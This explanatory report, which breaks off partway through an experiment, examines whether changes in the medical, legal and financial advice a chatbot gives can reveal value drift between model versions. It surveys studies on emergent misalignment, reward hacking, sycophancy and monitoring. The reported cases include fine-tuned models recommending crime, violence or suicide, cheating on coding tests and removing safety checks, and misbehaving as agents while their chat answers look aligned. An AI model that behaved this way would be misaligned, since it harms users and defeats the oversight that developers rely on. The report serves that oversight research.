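# Health, legal and financial advice as an early warning of value drift in AI models

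## What would it mean for advice to warn of a change in a model's values?

Developers retrain or replace large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, every few months and sometimes every few weeks. Each time, users get a new *version*, meaning a model as served after a given training run. Two versions may share one public name. A new version usually knows more than the old one, but it may also be less honest, take less care of the user's interests, or accept correction less readily. Developers do not always intend or notice such changes. Since hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots about their health, money and legal troubles, a decline in that advice might be one of the first visible signs of such changes.

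Suppose that one version of a model tells a man with a squeezing pain in his chest, spreading to his left arm, to call an ambulance, and the next version suggests an antacid and a rest. Doctors would agree that the first answer is right. On its *Chest pain* page, the NHS advises calling 999, the British emergency number, for sudden chest pain that does not go away or that spreads to the arm, neck or jaw. The change in advice shows that something about the model has changed, but does not necessarily mean that its values have.

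### How a version is made

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Anthropic used public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models of June 2026. A pretrained model can continue almost any text but has no settled way of responding to a user. The developer then fine-tunes it on questions paired with good answers, adjusting the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make those answers more probable.

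Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes its own answers to prompts, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-rated answers more likely. A common version of the method maximises the score minus a penalty for differing too much from the model as it was before this stage. The score combines several measures. For ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's written rules of behaviour, and whether users like them. The weight given to each measure affects how the trained model behaves.

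These procedures do not confine a change to the subject of the training examples. The same parameters produce the answers on chest pain, tenancy law and cake recipes, so "a change in parameters can change behavior anywhere", as Kaplan (2026) writes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan's examples include a 2024 finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning on entirely benign data can erode a model's safety training.

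Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found a side effect of this kind in *Value Drifts*. They fine-tuned small open models on two popular datasets for teaching models to follow instructions, and asked them 550 questions on contested topics at intervals during training. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, raised the probability that Llama-3-3B would take a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the shift was nearly complete after 9% of the training steps. Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, changed the probability of a neutral stance by one point and of a supportive stance by 15. The researchers suspect that WildChat made the model more neutral because the older OpenAI model tended to give noncommittal answers.

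Combining changes adds another risk. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then merges them into one update. In the GPT-4o update of April 2025, adjustments that had each looked beneficial may together have made the model flatter its users.

### Value drift and what resembles it

*Value drift* is a change between versions of a model, unintended by its developer, in stable tendencies such as honesty, care for the user or acceptance of correction. The tendencies must be stable because a model often answers the same question differently when asked twice, and that variation is not drift. Kaplan's broader term, "disposition drift", covers any change in such tendencies, intended or not. Bhatia and colleagues use a narrower definition, a shift in the stance a model takes on topics such as abortion or climate policy, and they exclude factual questions. A question about chest pain doesn't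 fit neatly into either category, since a good answer needs both medical facts and a judgement about how much risk to let a stranger take.

The version that recommends an antacid may simply have lost ability. To check, we can ask it, as an exam question, what a squeezing pain that spreads to the arm can mean. If it can't answer correctly, missing knowledge explains the bad advice. If it identifies a heart attack as a possible cause but still recommends the antacid to the man who has the pain, the advice must have another explanation.

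Advice that seems indifferent to a user's safety may not come from the model's values. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes a test, published in February 2026, of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product. The product sent users to care too late in more than half of the cases that physicians had judged to be emergencies. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) identified the test's format as a possible cause. The test had required a single letter from A to D as the answer and forbidden clarifying questions. On an asthma case of their own, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write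 freely; Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and when they re-ran the original 60 cases on six other models, free text scored slightly worse than the exam format (78.7% against 81.8%). The question's format clearly affects the results, but the direction of the effect varies, so no one could correct for it in advance.

A deliberate change of policy can also look like drift. A developer might decide that its chatbot sends too many people with heartburn to hospital, and train it to do so less often. Even if that decision were bad, it would not be value drift. Developers do work on this behaviour. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) lists better recognition of when someone may need urgent care among the improvements in GPT-5.5 Instant.

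An intended change is harder to distinguish from value drift when it spreads beyond the area it was meant for. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship problems to reduce sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. The rate of sycophancy in relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6, and it fell in other domains too, though too much else had changed between the versions for Anthropic to credit the new training data. This spread was welcome, but a harmful one would have been value drift caused by a deliberate policy. To tell the two apart, a reader of the answers would need to know what the developer had intended.

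An operator can also change the product around the model by rewriting the system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation), adding a safety filter, routing some questions to a different model, or shortening the reasoning the model does before it answers. Any of these can alter the chest-pain answer without changing the model's parameters. They can also hide a real change in the model. Anthropic found some regressions in replies to people discussing suicide and self-harm when it tested the model behind Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It largely addressed them by updating the system prompt of its own app, and left fixing them in training to future releases. A business that runs the same model under its own instructions would not automatically get that fix. The reasoning setting can also hide a change. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model on harmful medical advice and found that its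 answers were almost unchanged when it reasoned first but clearly shifted when reasoning was switched off.

To separate the effects of a model from those of the product built around it, testers can vary one and hold the other fixed. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) did this with models acting as reviewers of scientific papers. Changing the prompt or the software around a given model moved the share of papers it accepted by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between model versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. A gap that persists through every such change very probably comes from the model. Outsiders often cannot run this kind of test. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) sent identical prompts about funding startups to the same dated GPT-4.1 identifier in September 2025 and September 2026. The pattern of bias in the answers had changed significantly, but Facchini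 could not establish what had changed in the system behind the identifier.

### Why these three kinds of advice

Many people ask chatbots about health. OpenAI put the number who ask ChatGPT at more than 230 million a week in January 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (2026), and at more than 300 million by late July, in its own *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). These are a company's counts of its own traffic, but independent evidence also suggests that health is a common subject. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations shared by American volunteers and found that health was the main subject of 10.2% of them, the largest share of any of the 28 subjects.

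People ask AI fewer questions about law and money than about health. In the Rutgers data, about 4% of conversations concern the user's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. Among conversations seeking personal guidance from Claude, Anthropic put health and wellness at 27% and personal finance at 11%, with law outside the top four. About one in five Americans who had sought financial advice in the past year had turned to AI, according to a Gallup survey reported by Sentinel Colorado. Higher stakes partly offset the smaller number of questions. In a Stanford study of Claude conversations that Anthropic hosted, people were most likely to bring consequential work to the model when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions.

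With so many conversations, even a rare situation comes up often in monitoring. If only one in ten thousand of those 300 million people described chest pain, that would still be 30,000 conversations a week.

Experts can also check many of the answers. OpenAI works with more than 260 physicians, who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses and whose comments become grading criteria. Questions about a filing deadline or the interest on a credit-card debt also have checkable answers. Users' own judgments are a much weaker check. In the Pew Research Center report *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found that nearly all people who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, but users may well find reassuring advice helpful even when it is wrong.

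The more interesting reason is that advice puts interests in conflict. A model's values won't change the boiling point it gives for water, but they may change what it tells a frightened user who wants to hear that the pain is nothing. Reassurance may earn a better rating than an instruction to go to hospital. Anthropic's financial example of sycophancy is calling an expensive purchase "a great investment in yourself". The provider may also gain from longer conversations or from steering people towards a product, while fear of liability may push it to send everyone to a professional. OpenAI's promise not to use connected medical records to target advertising addresses the worry about commercial interests.

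However, advice also depends on a model's knowledge, which is improving fast. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that the rate of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. A version with better medical knowledge but less care for the user could score higher overall than its predecessor, which would hide the drift in its values.

Experts also disagree about the right level of care. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a physician re-examine 15 contested answers, the physician's judgment fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only six. The sample was deliberately hard and would not have included a clear case such as pain spreading down the arm. But a monitor built only from clear cases could miss a change in values, because a model is likely to keep getting those cases right. In the Mount Sinai study, ChatGPT Health did well on textbook emergencies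 and failed on subtler ones.

Flattery is more common in some other domains than in health, law and money. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship advice might well show a drift towards flattery sooner, but it has no agreed correct answers to check it against. The case for using health, legal and financial advice as a warning therefore rests more on how easily it can be checked than on any special closeness to a model's values. It also assumes that values and advice change together. The main evidence for this is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, begins to misbehave broadly.

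### Monitors and their errors

A *canary set* is a fixed set of questions put to every version of a model at regular intervals to reveal changes in the answers. A *regression suite* is a set of graded tests that a developer runs on a candidate model before release to check that nothing has got worse. Live monitoring means grading samples of real conversations after release. It runs alongside a *user-report pipeline*, through which a company collects, sorts and acts on ratings, complaints and incident reports.

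A *judge*, a language model that grades another model's answers, does most of this grading. Judges make mistakes, but Kaplan argues that a judge's biases largely cancel when it grades both the old and new versions of a model, unless the whole change is of a kind the judge can't detect. This holds only if the judge stays the same, so an upgraded judge has to grade the old answers again.

Two numbers describe how good a monitor is. *Sensitivity* is the share of real shifts of a given size that it detects. If the share of answers advising urgent care for chest pain fell from 96% to 90%, a monitor that would detect a fall of that size eight times in ten has a sensitivity of 80% to it. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of versions without value drift for which the monitor raises an alarm. An alarm set off by a new system prompt counts as false on this definition, even though the advice changed.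 Lowering the threshold for an alarm raises both numbers. Kaplan complains that studies of drift seldom report how much results differ between runs of an unchanged model, which a reader needs to know to judge, for example, a rise in the misalignment rate from 0.4% to 0.9%.

### What "early" can mean

A warning can come during training, while the developer can still stop the run or change the data. The immigration result suggests that signs of a change may be visible soon after fine-tuning begins. Developers can look for them by questioning copies of the model saved during training or by examining its internal activity, though the second method does not necessarily give an earlier warning. In work by Nghiem and colleagues that Kaplan reviews, the internal signal became significant at about the same point in training as the misbehaviour became measurable in the model's answers.

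A warning before release comes later, when the model is finished. At that point no member of the public has acted on the model's advice, and the developer can still hold the model back. Only the developer and any testers it invites can give or receive this kind of warning.

After release, "early" can only mean before the harm has spread widely. Hospitals, regulators and independent researchers mostly have to use this meaning, because they first get access to a version when everyone else does. Facchini found that providers' notice periods for changing or retiring a model ranged from zero to six months. More than 40 million people a day turn to ChatGPT for health information, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). Someone who runs a canary set once a month could therefore detect an unannounced change four weeks late, after a great many conversations.

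## When a model's values shift, does its advice get worse?

Suppose a model learns to cheat on the tests that check its code while training on programming tasks. That training didn't involve medicine, so a monitor of health advice would detect the change only if the model also began to give the man with chest pain different advice.

Most experiments on emergent misalignment train a model to give bad advice and then look for general misbehaviour. Using advice as an early warning requires evidence of the reverse, that a shift in values, whatever its cause, affects the model's advice. If a model's conduct in different fields had a common cause, the effect would run in both directions, so the experiments with bad advice are encouraging but not conclusive.

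### How bad advice spreads

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on code rather than advice. Their training data paired 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained a security hole and didn't warn about it. When they asked the model about other things, it sometimes declared that AI should enslave humanity, or recommended violence as a way to make quick cash. Kaplan notes in a review of this work that the same insecure code had little effect when the training data presented it as educational. So the model had apparently learned something about the intentions behind such answers, as well as a habit of writing poor code.

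*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect as misbehaviour that appears on subjects outside the training data. A loss of ability alone does not count. A model trained on bad medical advice does not meet this definition just by giving bad medical advice, because that is what it was trained to do.

Insecure code produced a fairly weak effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers picked afterwards as interesting, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Qwen-Coder-32B, the open model that showed the effect best, also gave misaligned answers 6% of the time, and only 67% of its answers were coherent enough to make sense as replies.

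Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) got a much stronger effect by switching from code to advice. They fine-tuned open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. The models then gave misaligned answers to general questions up to 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers were coherent. The effect appeared even in a very small model, with half a billion parameters.

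At about the same time, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested a wider range of subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields: health, law, personal finance, education, careers, car maintenance, mathematics and science. It also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer in each field. All the sets of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, to a similar degree and more strongly than insecure code did, while the correct answers did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a copy trained only on wrong advice about car maintenance began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

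Training on subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than training on obviously wrong ones. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because the judge excluded absurd answers as incoherent and the obviously wrong data produced more of them. Still, training data can do harm without looking alarming.

Developers do not knowingly train on wrong answers, but a faulty scoring system could reward them by accident, so a reinforcement-learning version of the experiment is closer to how drift might arise in practice. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, wrote its own replies to questions on health, law, car maintenance and coding, and a judge rewarded the inaccurate ones. Misalignment grew as training went on, and it grew more in a copy of o3-mini that had never had safety training. The model was given no bad answers to imitate, only a score for each reply. Because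 a score carries very little information, Wang and colleagues infer that the broad tendency toward misalignment was already in the model and that training brought it out.

They looked for that tendency inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that broke the model's internal activity into 2.1 million separate features. They listed the features that had become more active after training on wrong answers, then turned each one up or down to see its effect. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down made the misaligned copies behave better. In the main experiments, its activity distinguished every misaligned copy from every aligned one.

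Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its pretraining text. Training it on bad advice favours the characters who would give such advice, so the model also takes on their other behaviour. If that is right, it helps with monitoring, because anything that strengthens such a character should also affect the model's advice on health and money.

Turner and Soligo's group later found out why a model trained to give bad advice on one subject also becomes misaligned on others. To train a model that gave bad medical advice but behaved normally otherwise, they had to add a penalty for every change in its answers on other subjects. With the penalty, up to 65% of the medical advice was bad and none of the general answers were misaligned. But general misalignment fitted the training data better and took a smaller change to the parameters. When they removed the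 penalty and went on training, the model became misaligned in general.

### An internal signal that moves first

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of wrong answers in a training set of fixed size. Misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers were wrong, while code required three quarters and produced only mild misalignment. The toxic-persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the answers were wrong, even though the misalignment score was still zero for both subjects.

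A developer who can read a model's internal activity may therefore get a warning that they couldn't get by questioning the model. Nghiem and colleagues, by contrast, found that the internal signal and the misbehaviour became detectable at about the same time. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since Wang and colleagues varied the amount of bad data, while Nghiem and colleagues followed a model through training. Wang and colleagues also had an easy case, because they already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for and compared models before and after a short round of fine-tuning. Two public versions of a model may differ by months of training.

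The zero also doesn't rule out advice that had merely become careless, because their test counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. A monitor that grades the quality of medical answers might have detected a change at 5% that this test could not.

### Is it broad, or just bad advice about other things?

In a public discussion of Turner and Soligo's results, one reader objected that they did not show broad misalignment. Training on insecure code had led to bad answers in ordinary conversation only a few per cent of the time. The much higher rates came after the researchers made the training data more like the test, so that both were in plain English and involved a person asking what to do. The reader saw bad medical advice and bad relationship advice as similar, and thought the results showed how hard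 it is for misalignment to spread between areas that are really different.

The researchers replied that by "domain" they meant a subject. In their view, a model that learns to recommend the wrong vitamin and then recommends a pyramid scheme or the murder of a husband has generalized to quite different subjects, even if all three are advice. As an example of broader generalization, they cited an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which cheating on code led to deception.

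What counts as "broad" is a matter of taste, but later measurements support the reader's factual point. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models from three families on wrong advice about cars, careers and education, and all of them became misaligned. After training on bad career advice, one 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. The models did worst on questions about safety and harm, which more often ask for advice. Questions about the model's own personality and view of the world were furthest from the training data. The 44 questions that Wang and colleagues used also lean towards safety and harm, with about 23% concerning health and another 39% concerning unethical plans, dangerous activities or users in a vulnerable state.

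Schreiber and Goldstein made the clearest comparison, trying both kinds of training on 12 open models of very different sizes. Training on insecure code caused consistent misalignment in 2 of the models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Another three became misaligned in one training run but not in a repeat. Training on reckless medical advice caused consistent misalignment in all 12. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to the similarity between questions about harming someone and questions about a patient's safety.

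Training a model on bad advice in one field evidently worsens its advice in others, so a monitor could use health questions to detect a problem that began with financial data. But this gives little reason to expect a problem that began in coding, or in a model's work as an agent (carrying out tasks with software tools), to affect its answers to health questions.

### Shifts that began outside advice

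Some evidence suggests that a model's advice does get worse when its values shift. Betley's insecure-code model, for example, gave worse advice, including telling users to electrocute themselves. Wang and colleagues compiled "misalignment profiles", which record how often a model shows each of several kinds of misbehaviour. Models trained on insecure code were less misaligned than the advice-trained models in every category, and notably less likely to give incorrect answers. When they did misbehave, they were more likely to talk about wanting control or violating someone's privacy, while the advice-trained models were more likely to give users harmful advice. Monitoring advice can therefore detect some misaligned models much more easily than others.

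Wang and colleagues also found an unplanned shift in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained, for internal testing, to answer every request. Before any further fine-tuning, 7% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. In about half of these, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked a harmless question about how to handle a problem in their life. Fine-tuning on harmless datasets written by people made such answers up to three times as common. A general change in what the model was willing to say had affected its personal advice, but the two were closely related, since its training had included answering requests for self-harm instructions.

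Training a model to change its tone can also make its advice worse. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the model's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content, then fine-tuned five models on them, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. Errors on a set of medical questions rose by 8.6 percentage points. The models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and their scores on general knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same, except that the smallest model scored lower on general knowledge. When the researchers rewrote the replies to sound cold instead, two of the models made about as many errors as before, or fewer, so fine-tuning alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

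This fits the definition of value drift well, because a developer could want a friendlier model and get a less honest one. The warm models were also much more likely to agree with users who stated a false belief. Across four sets of questions on medicine, general facts and misinformation, warmth raised the error rate by an average of 6.8 percentage points when the question came without personal context and 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness. A monitor that uses only exam-style questions would therefore detect about half of the added errors that a sad user would encounter.

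The study that comes closest to testing the assumption directly looked at improvement rather than decline. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) generated difficult conversations around fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the intended trait. For comparison, they trained another model on the usual data alone, using the same amount of computation.

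One training run left out every conversation about health or science. The model still improved on ten tests of health and mental-health answers, some of which use grading criteria written by physicians, so better conduct in other fields had carried over to its medical advice. Another run used only conversations about health, and the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

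In a control run, the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness, and the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten representative tests. Practising on such conversations was therefore not enough, and the gains came from rewarding good conduct.

If honesty and care can rise together across subjects, they can presumably fall together too, but this is an extrapolation, since bad habits may spread more or less easily than good ones. The run without health data still included conversations about law, business and education, so it does not show that a change confined to, say, coding would affect health advice. The model trained on all the subjects also became slightly more cautious in everyday chat, refusing 2.7% of requests, compared with 1.5% for the model without the extra training. Refusals explain only part of the gain, because the model with the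 extra training still did better on 19 of 20 tests when both models answered.

### Shifts that advice could miss

Cheating on code is probably the most realistic source of drift in this literature, because developers use reinforcement learning heavily on programming tasks and models do find ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. This is known as reward hacking. Wang and colleagues examined two models that had learned to do it. The first was a GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of tampering with tests. The second, a model in the o3-mini family, learned to reward hack on its own under a weak grader and did so about 80% of the time by the end of training.

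Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, where more than a fifth of the questions are about health. Yet both had become more deceptive. They more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools they did not have, and more often removed safety checks that interfered with a goal. The GPT-4o model also invented more facts about events after its training data ended. Its toxic-persona feature was more active than in a comparison model that did not cheat, but less active than in the models trained on bad advice.

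This is the strongest evidence against relying on advice. A monitor that looks for shocking answers about hangovers and pregnancy would have passed both models. A better-designed monitor might not have, because some of this deception could surface in ordinary advice. For example, a model without internet access cannot honestly give a number when someone asks for today's mortgage rate. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that training on health conversations reduced cheating on code, which also suggests some connection between advice and cheating. Nobody knows how strong that connection is in a model that has just started to cheat.

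Schreiber and Goldstein's results also suggest that malice and dishonesty can appear separately. They tested whether their code-trained models repeated common falsehoods, using a standard benchmark. Scores got significantly worse in 13 of their training runs, while scores on their broader alignment test got worse in 7. Only 5 runs got worse on both. Checking whether answers are true would therefore have caught more of the damage than checking for ill will, though either check alone would have missed some.

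Domingues and colleagues measured this kind of mismatch more systematically. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and tracked eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and hallucination (making things up). They express each shift as a fraction of the largest possible increase in that behaviour. If a model showed a behaviour at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, the shift is (r′ − r)/(1 − r), so a rise from 20% to 40% is a shift of 0.25.

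Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most studies use, but discrimination shifted by 0.18. Training on wrong mathematics also produced none, but deception shifted by 0.31. (Deception was already common. If the starting rate was 60%, a shift of 0.31 means about 12 percentage points.) The eight questions track the overall amount of change well but are much worse at showing what kind of change occurred. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on them, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

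The dataset of wrong financial advice was an exception. It scored higher on the usual questions than a dataset that taught sycophancy, even though the sycophancy data caused more than twice as much change overall. Open-ended questions, many of which invite advice, seem to exaggerate drift from bad advice and understate drift from other sources.

The newest models in the study shifted least. Gemma-4-31B had an average shift of 0.079, mostly in deception, and Qwen3.8-27B had an average shift of only 0.001. Qwen may have changed so little because the fine-tuning method adds small sets of parameters that reach only part of its unusual architecture. If newer models do limit the spread of such damage, there will be less value drift to find, but any drift that occurs will also affect advice less often.

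Training can also improve a model's chat answers without changing the rest of its behaviour. In related work that Kaplan reviews, safety training on chat-style prompts made a model's chat answers look aligned, but the model still misbehaved when acting as an agent. Advice is a chat task, so monitoring it would test the behaviour that training had improved and could miss the misbehaviour that remained.

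### Bad advice without a wider shift

The opposite error is also possible, because a model's advice can get worse while its values elsewhere stay the same. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models on each of Turner and Soligo's three datasets, but ordinary chat made up half of the training data. Five of the six fine-tuned models showed almost no misalignment on general questions. The exception, Qwen3-8B trained on risky financial advice, showed 18% misalignment, with an uncertainty of 8 points either way because the test had only ten questions.

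Real training runs contain a lot of ordinary data, so this finding is probably more relevant to commercial models than experiments on pure bad advice are. But dilution does not always work. Turner and Soligo's group mixed bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects, and their 14-billion-parameter model became broadly misaligned when the bad advice made up only a sixth of the total. The models and the harmless data both differed between the studies, and it is not clear which difference matters. Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which such remedies only hid the problem, because the models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when something in the conversation triggered it.

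Training a model on ordinary human errors seems less dangerous than training it on errors written deliberately. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong mathematical solutions and other flawed material written by real people, under 1% of its answers were misaligned as long as the model remained coherent. A developer who accidentally includes poor medical answers in the training data may get a model that is worse at medicine but not misaligned.

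Jagadeesh and colleagues took the model that had practised good conduct, and an earlier model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned both on bad medical advice. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, the earlier model's score fell by 0.35 and the other's by 0.31. On a general test of misalignment, the earlier model's score fell by 0.36 and the other's by only 0.08. Someone who saw only the health scores would have concluded that the fine-tuning had affected both models about equally. Because only one model had gone through reinforcement learning, the researchers can't tell whether practising good conduct made it more resistant or whether any long reinforcement learning would have done the same.

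### Do models that behave well in everyday chat behave well when the stakes are high?

All these experiments damage or improve a model on purpose. Another approach is to check whether released models that do well in ordinary conversation also do well in extreme situations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, made the only comparison of this kind. They took 10,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection of real chats from 2023 and 2024, and had 15 models from four companies write a new final reply to each. GPT-5.4 Thinking then judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned.

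They compared the resulting order with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages long invented conversations to draw out deception, help with misuse, resistance to oversight and similar behaviour. Across the eleven models that appeared in both, the rank correlation was 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Of the 55 pairs of models, 53 were in the same order in both rankings.

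Models rank in the same order on WildChat conversations as on staged tests of sabotage and deceit. This is surprising because about two thirds of the conversations contain no more than two messages from the user, and in 3% the user only says hello.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for why WildChat and Petri agree, and do not choose between them. WildChat may pick up a broad tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. If so, everyday conversation, including advice, would be a good place to look for value drift. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults such as making things up, complying too readily or handling uncertainty badly. If so, the two methods agree because both measure general quality, and their agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious misbehaviour.

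The more cautious reading looks better supported. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that four narrower tests of AI agents ranked 12 models in essentially unrelated orders. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest at refusing harmful tasks, but on another of the tests, attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads succeeded against them every time. Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.107 between different alignment tests across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, which is weak but more than chance would produce. In contrast, *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports that 37 alignment behaviours form a single general factor.

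Averaging may explain part of the disagreement. WildChat and Petri both combine many kinds of failure into one score, and a weak common factor shows up far more clearly in a broad average than in any single test. If so, a monitor that pools many kinds of advice would be a better choice than one that tests only advice about chest pain.

There are reasons to discount the 0.97 as well. An OpenAI model did the judging, although a different OpenAI judge gave nearly the same order, and Sheahan and Carroll had to infer the names of some models in the Petri results from their release dates. More importantly, the comparison is between different models rather than between a model and its drifted successor. Both sets of results show a similar trend over time, and if newer models do better at everything, the rankings will agree even if neither kind of behaviour depends on the other. A version that became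 more deceptive as an agent could still have good chat scores. Sheahan and Carroll found WildChat a much weaker guide to agentic failures.

The table shows what the evidence implies for different sources of drift. The last column is a judgement that assumes the monitor grades answers for honesty and quality as well as checking whether they are dangerous.

| Source of drift | What experiments found | Would advice be expected to show it? |
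|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice in the training data, in any field | Broad misalignment in every open model that Paulo and colleagues tested; in GPT-4o from about 25% wrong health answers, according to Wang and colleagues | Yes, but at lower doses an internal signal may move first |
| Wrong advice diluted with ordinary chat | No wider misalignment in five of the six models of Karvonen and colleagues | Yes in the affected field, where it could look like a wider shift in values |
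| Training for a warmer tone | More medical errors and more agreement with false beliefs, in the work of Ibrahim and colleagues | Yes, especially with users who are sad or mistaken |
| Training a model never to refuse | Rare but extreme answers to people with personal problems, in one model that Wang and colleagues examined | Yes, if the monitor reads enough answers |
| Weaker rewards for honesty and care in general | Only the reverse tested: Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded such traits outside health, and health answers improved | Probably |
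| Insecure code in the training data | Consistent misalignment in 2 of the 12 open models of Schreiber and Goldstein, with less harmful advice than after training on bad advice | Sometimes, and weakly |
| Cheating on programming tasks | More deception but 0% on the main misalignment test of Wang and colleagues | Doubtful, except perhaps as false confidence |
| Misbehaviour as an agent that remains after chat-style safety training | Chat answers that look aligned, in work that Kaplan reviews | No |

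## What happened when researchers planted a known amount of drift?

To test how well a model's advice tracks its values, a researcher could shift the values by known amounts and measure both. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, did something close to this in October 2026, using a method laboratories use to check their instruments. Before trusting a scale, a laboratory weighs one object twice to see whether the readings agree, weighs objects of known weight, and works out the smallest difference the scale can detect. Kaplan ran similar checks on a set of questions about a model's values, and also recorded how often the altered models gave harmful medical advice.

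### How the experiment worked

Kaplan used two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and a setting switches this off. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct always answers directly. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of both on 6,000 medical questions, pairing some with correct answers and others with subtly harmful ones that Turner and Soligo's group had released. The share of harmful answers, or dose, ranged from 0% to 100%. Every copy got the same questions and the same amount of training, and each larger dose included all the harmful answers from the smaller ones.

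The researchers compared the other copies with the 0% copy, which was trained only on correct advice, rather than with the original model. Even fine-tuning on good answers can change a model, so comparing two fine-tuned copies isolates the effect of the harmful content.

The study measured values with three sets of questions. The first set had 30 questions that offered the model a chance to gain resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task needed, and only a reply that declined counted as aligned. The second had 30 questions about whether the model would accept being stopped or modified by its operator. Each question in these two sets came in six wordings. The third set was 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, which the model should refuse. A larger Llama model judged the replies. In a check of 60 replies, its labels matched those of the reviewers (Kaplan and an AI assistant)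 for 96% of the replies that took a clear position. The study defines drift as the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers relative to the 0% copy.

Each copy also answered 240 medical questions that were not in its training data, and the judge labelled each answer harmful or safe. When Kaplan tested the judge on answers of known quality, it passed all the correct ones but caught only 77% of the harmful ones. The rates of harmful answers below are therefore too low. If the judge missed the models' own harmful answers equally often, a measured rate of 54% would mean a true rate of about 70%.

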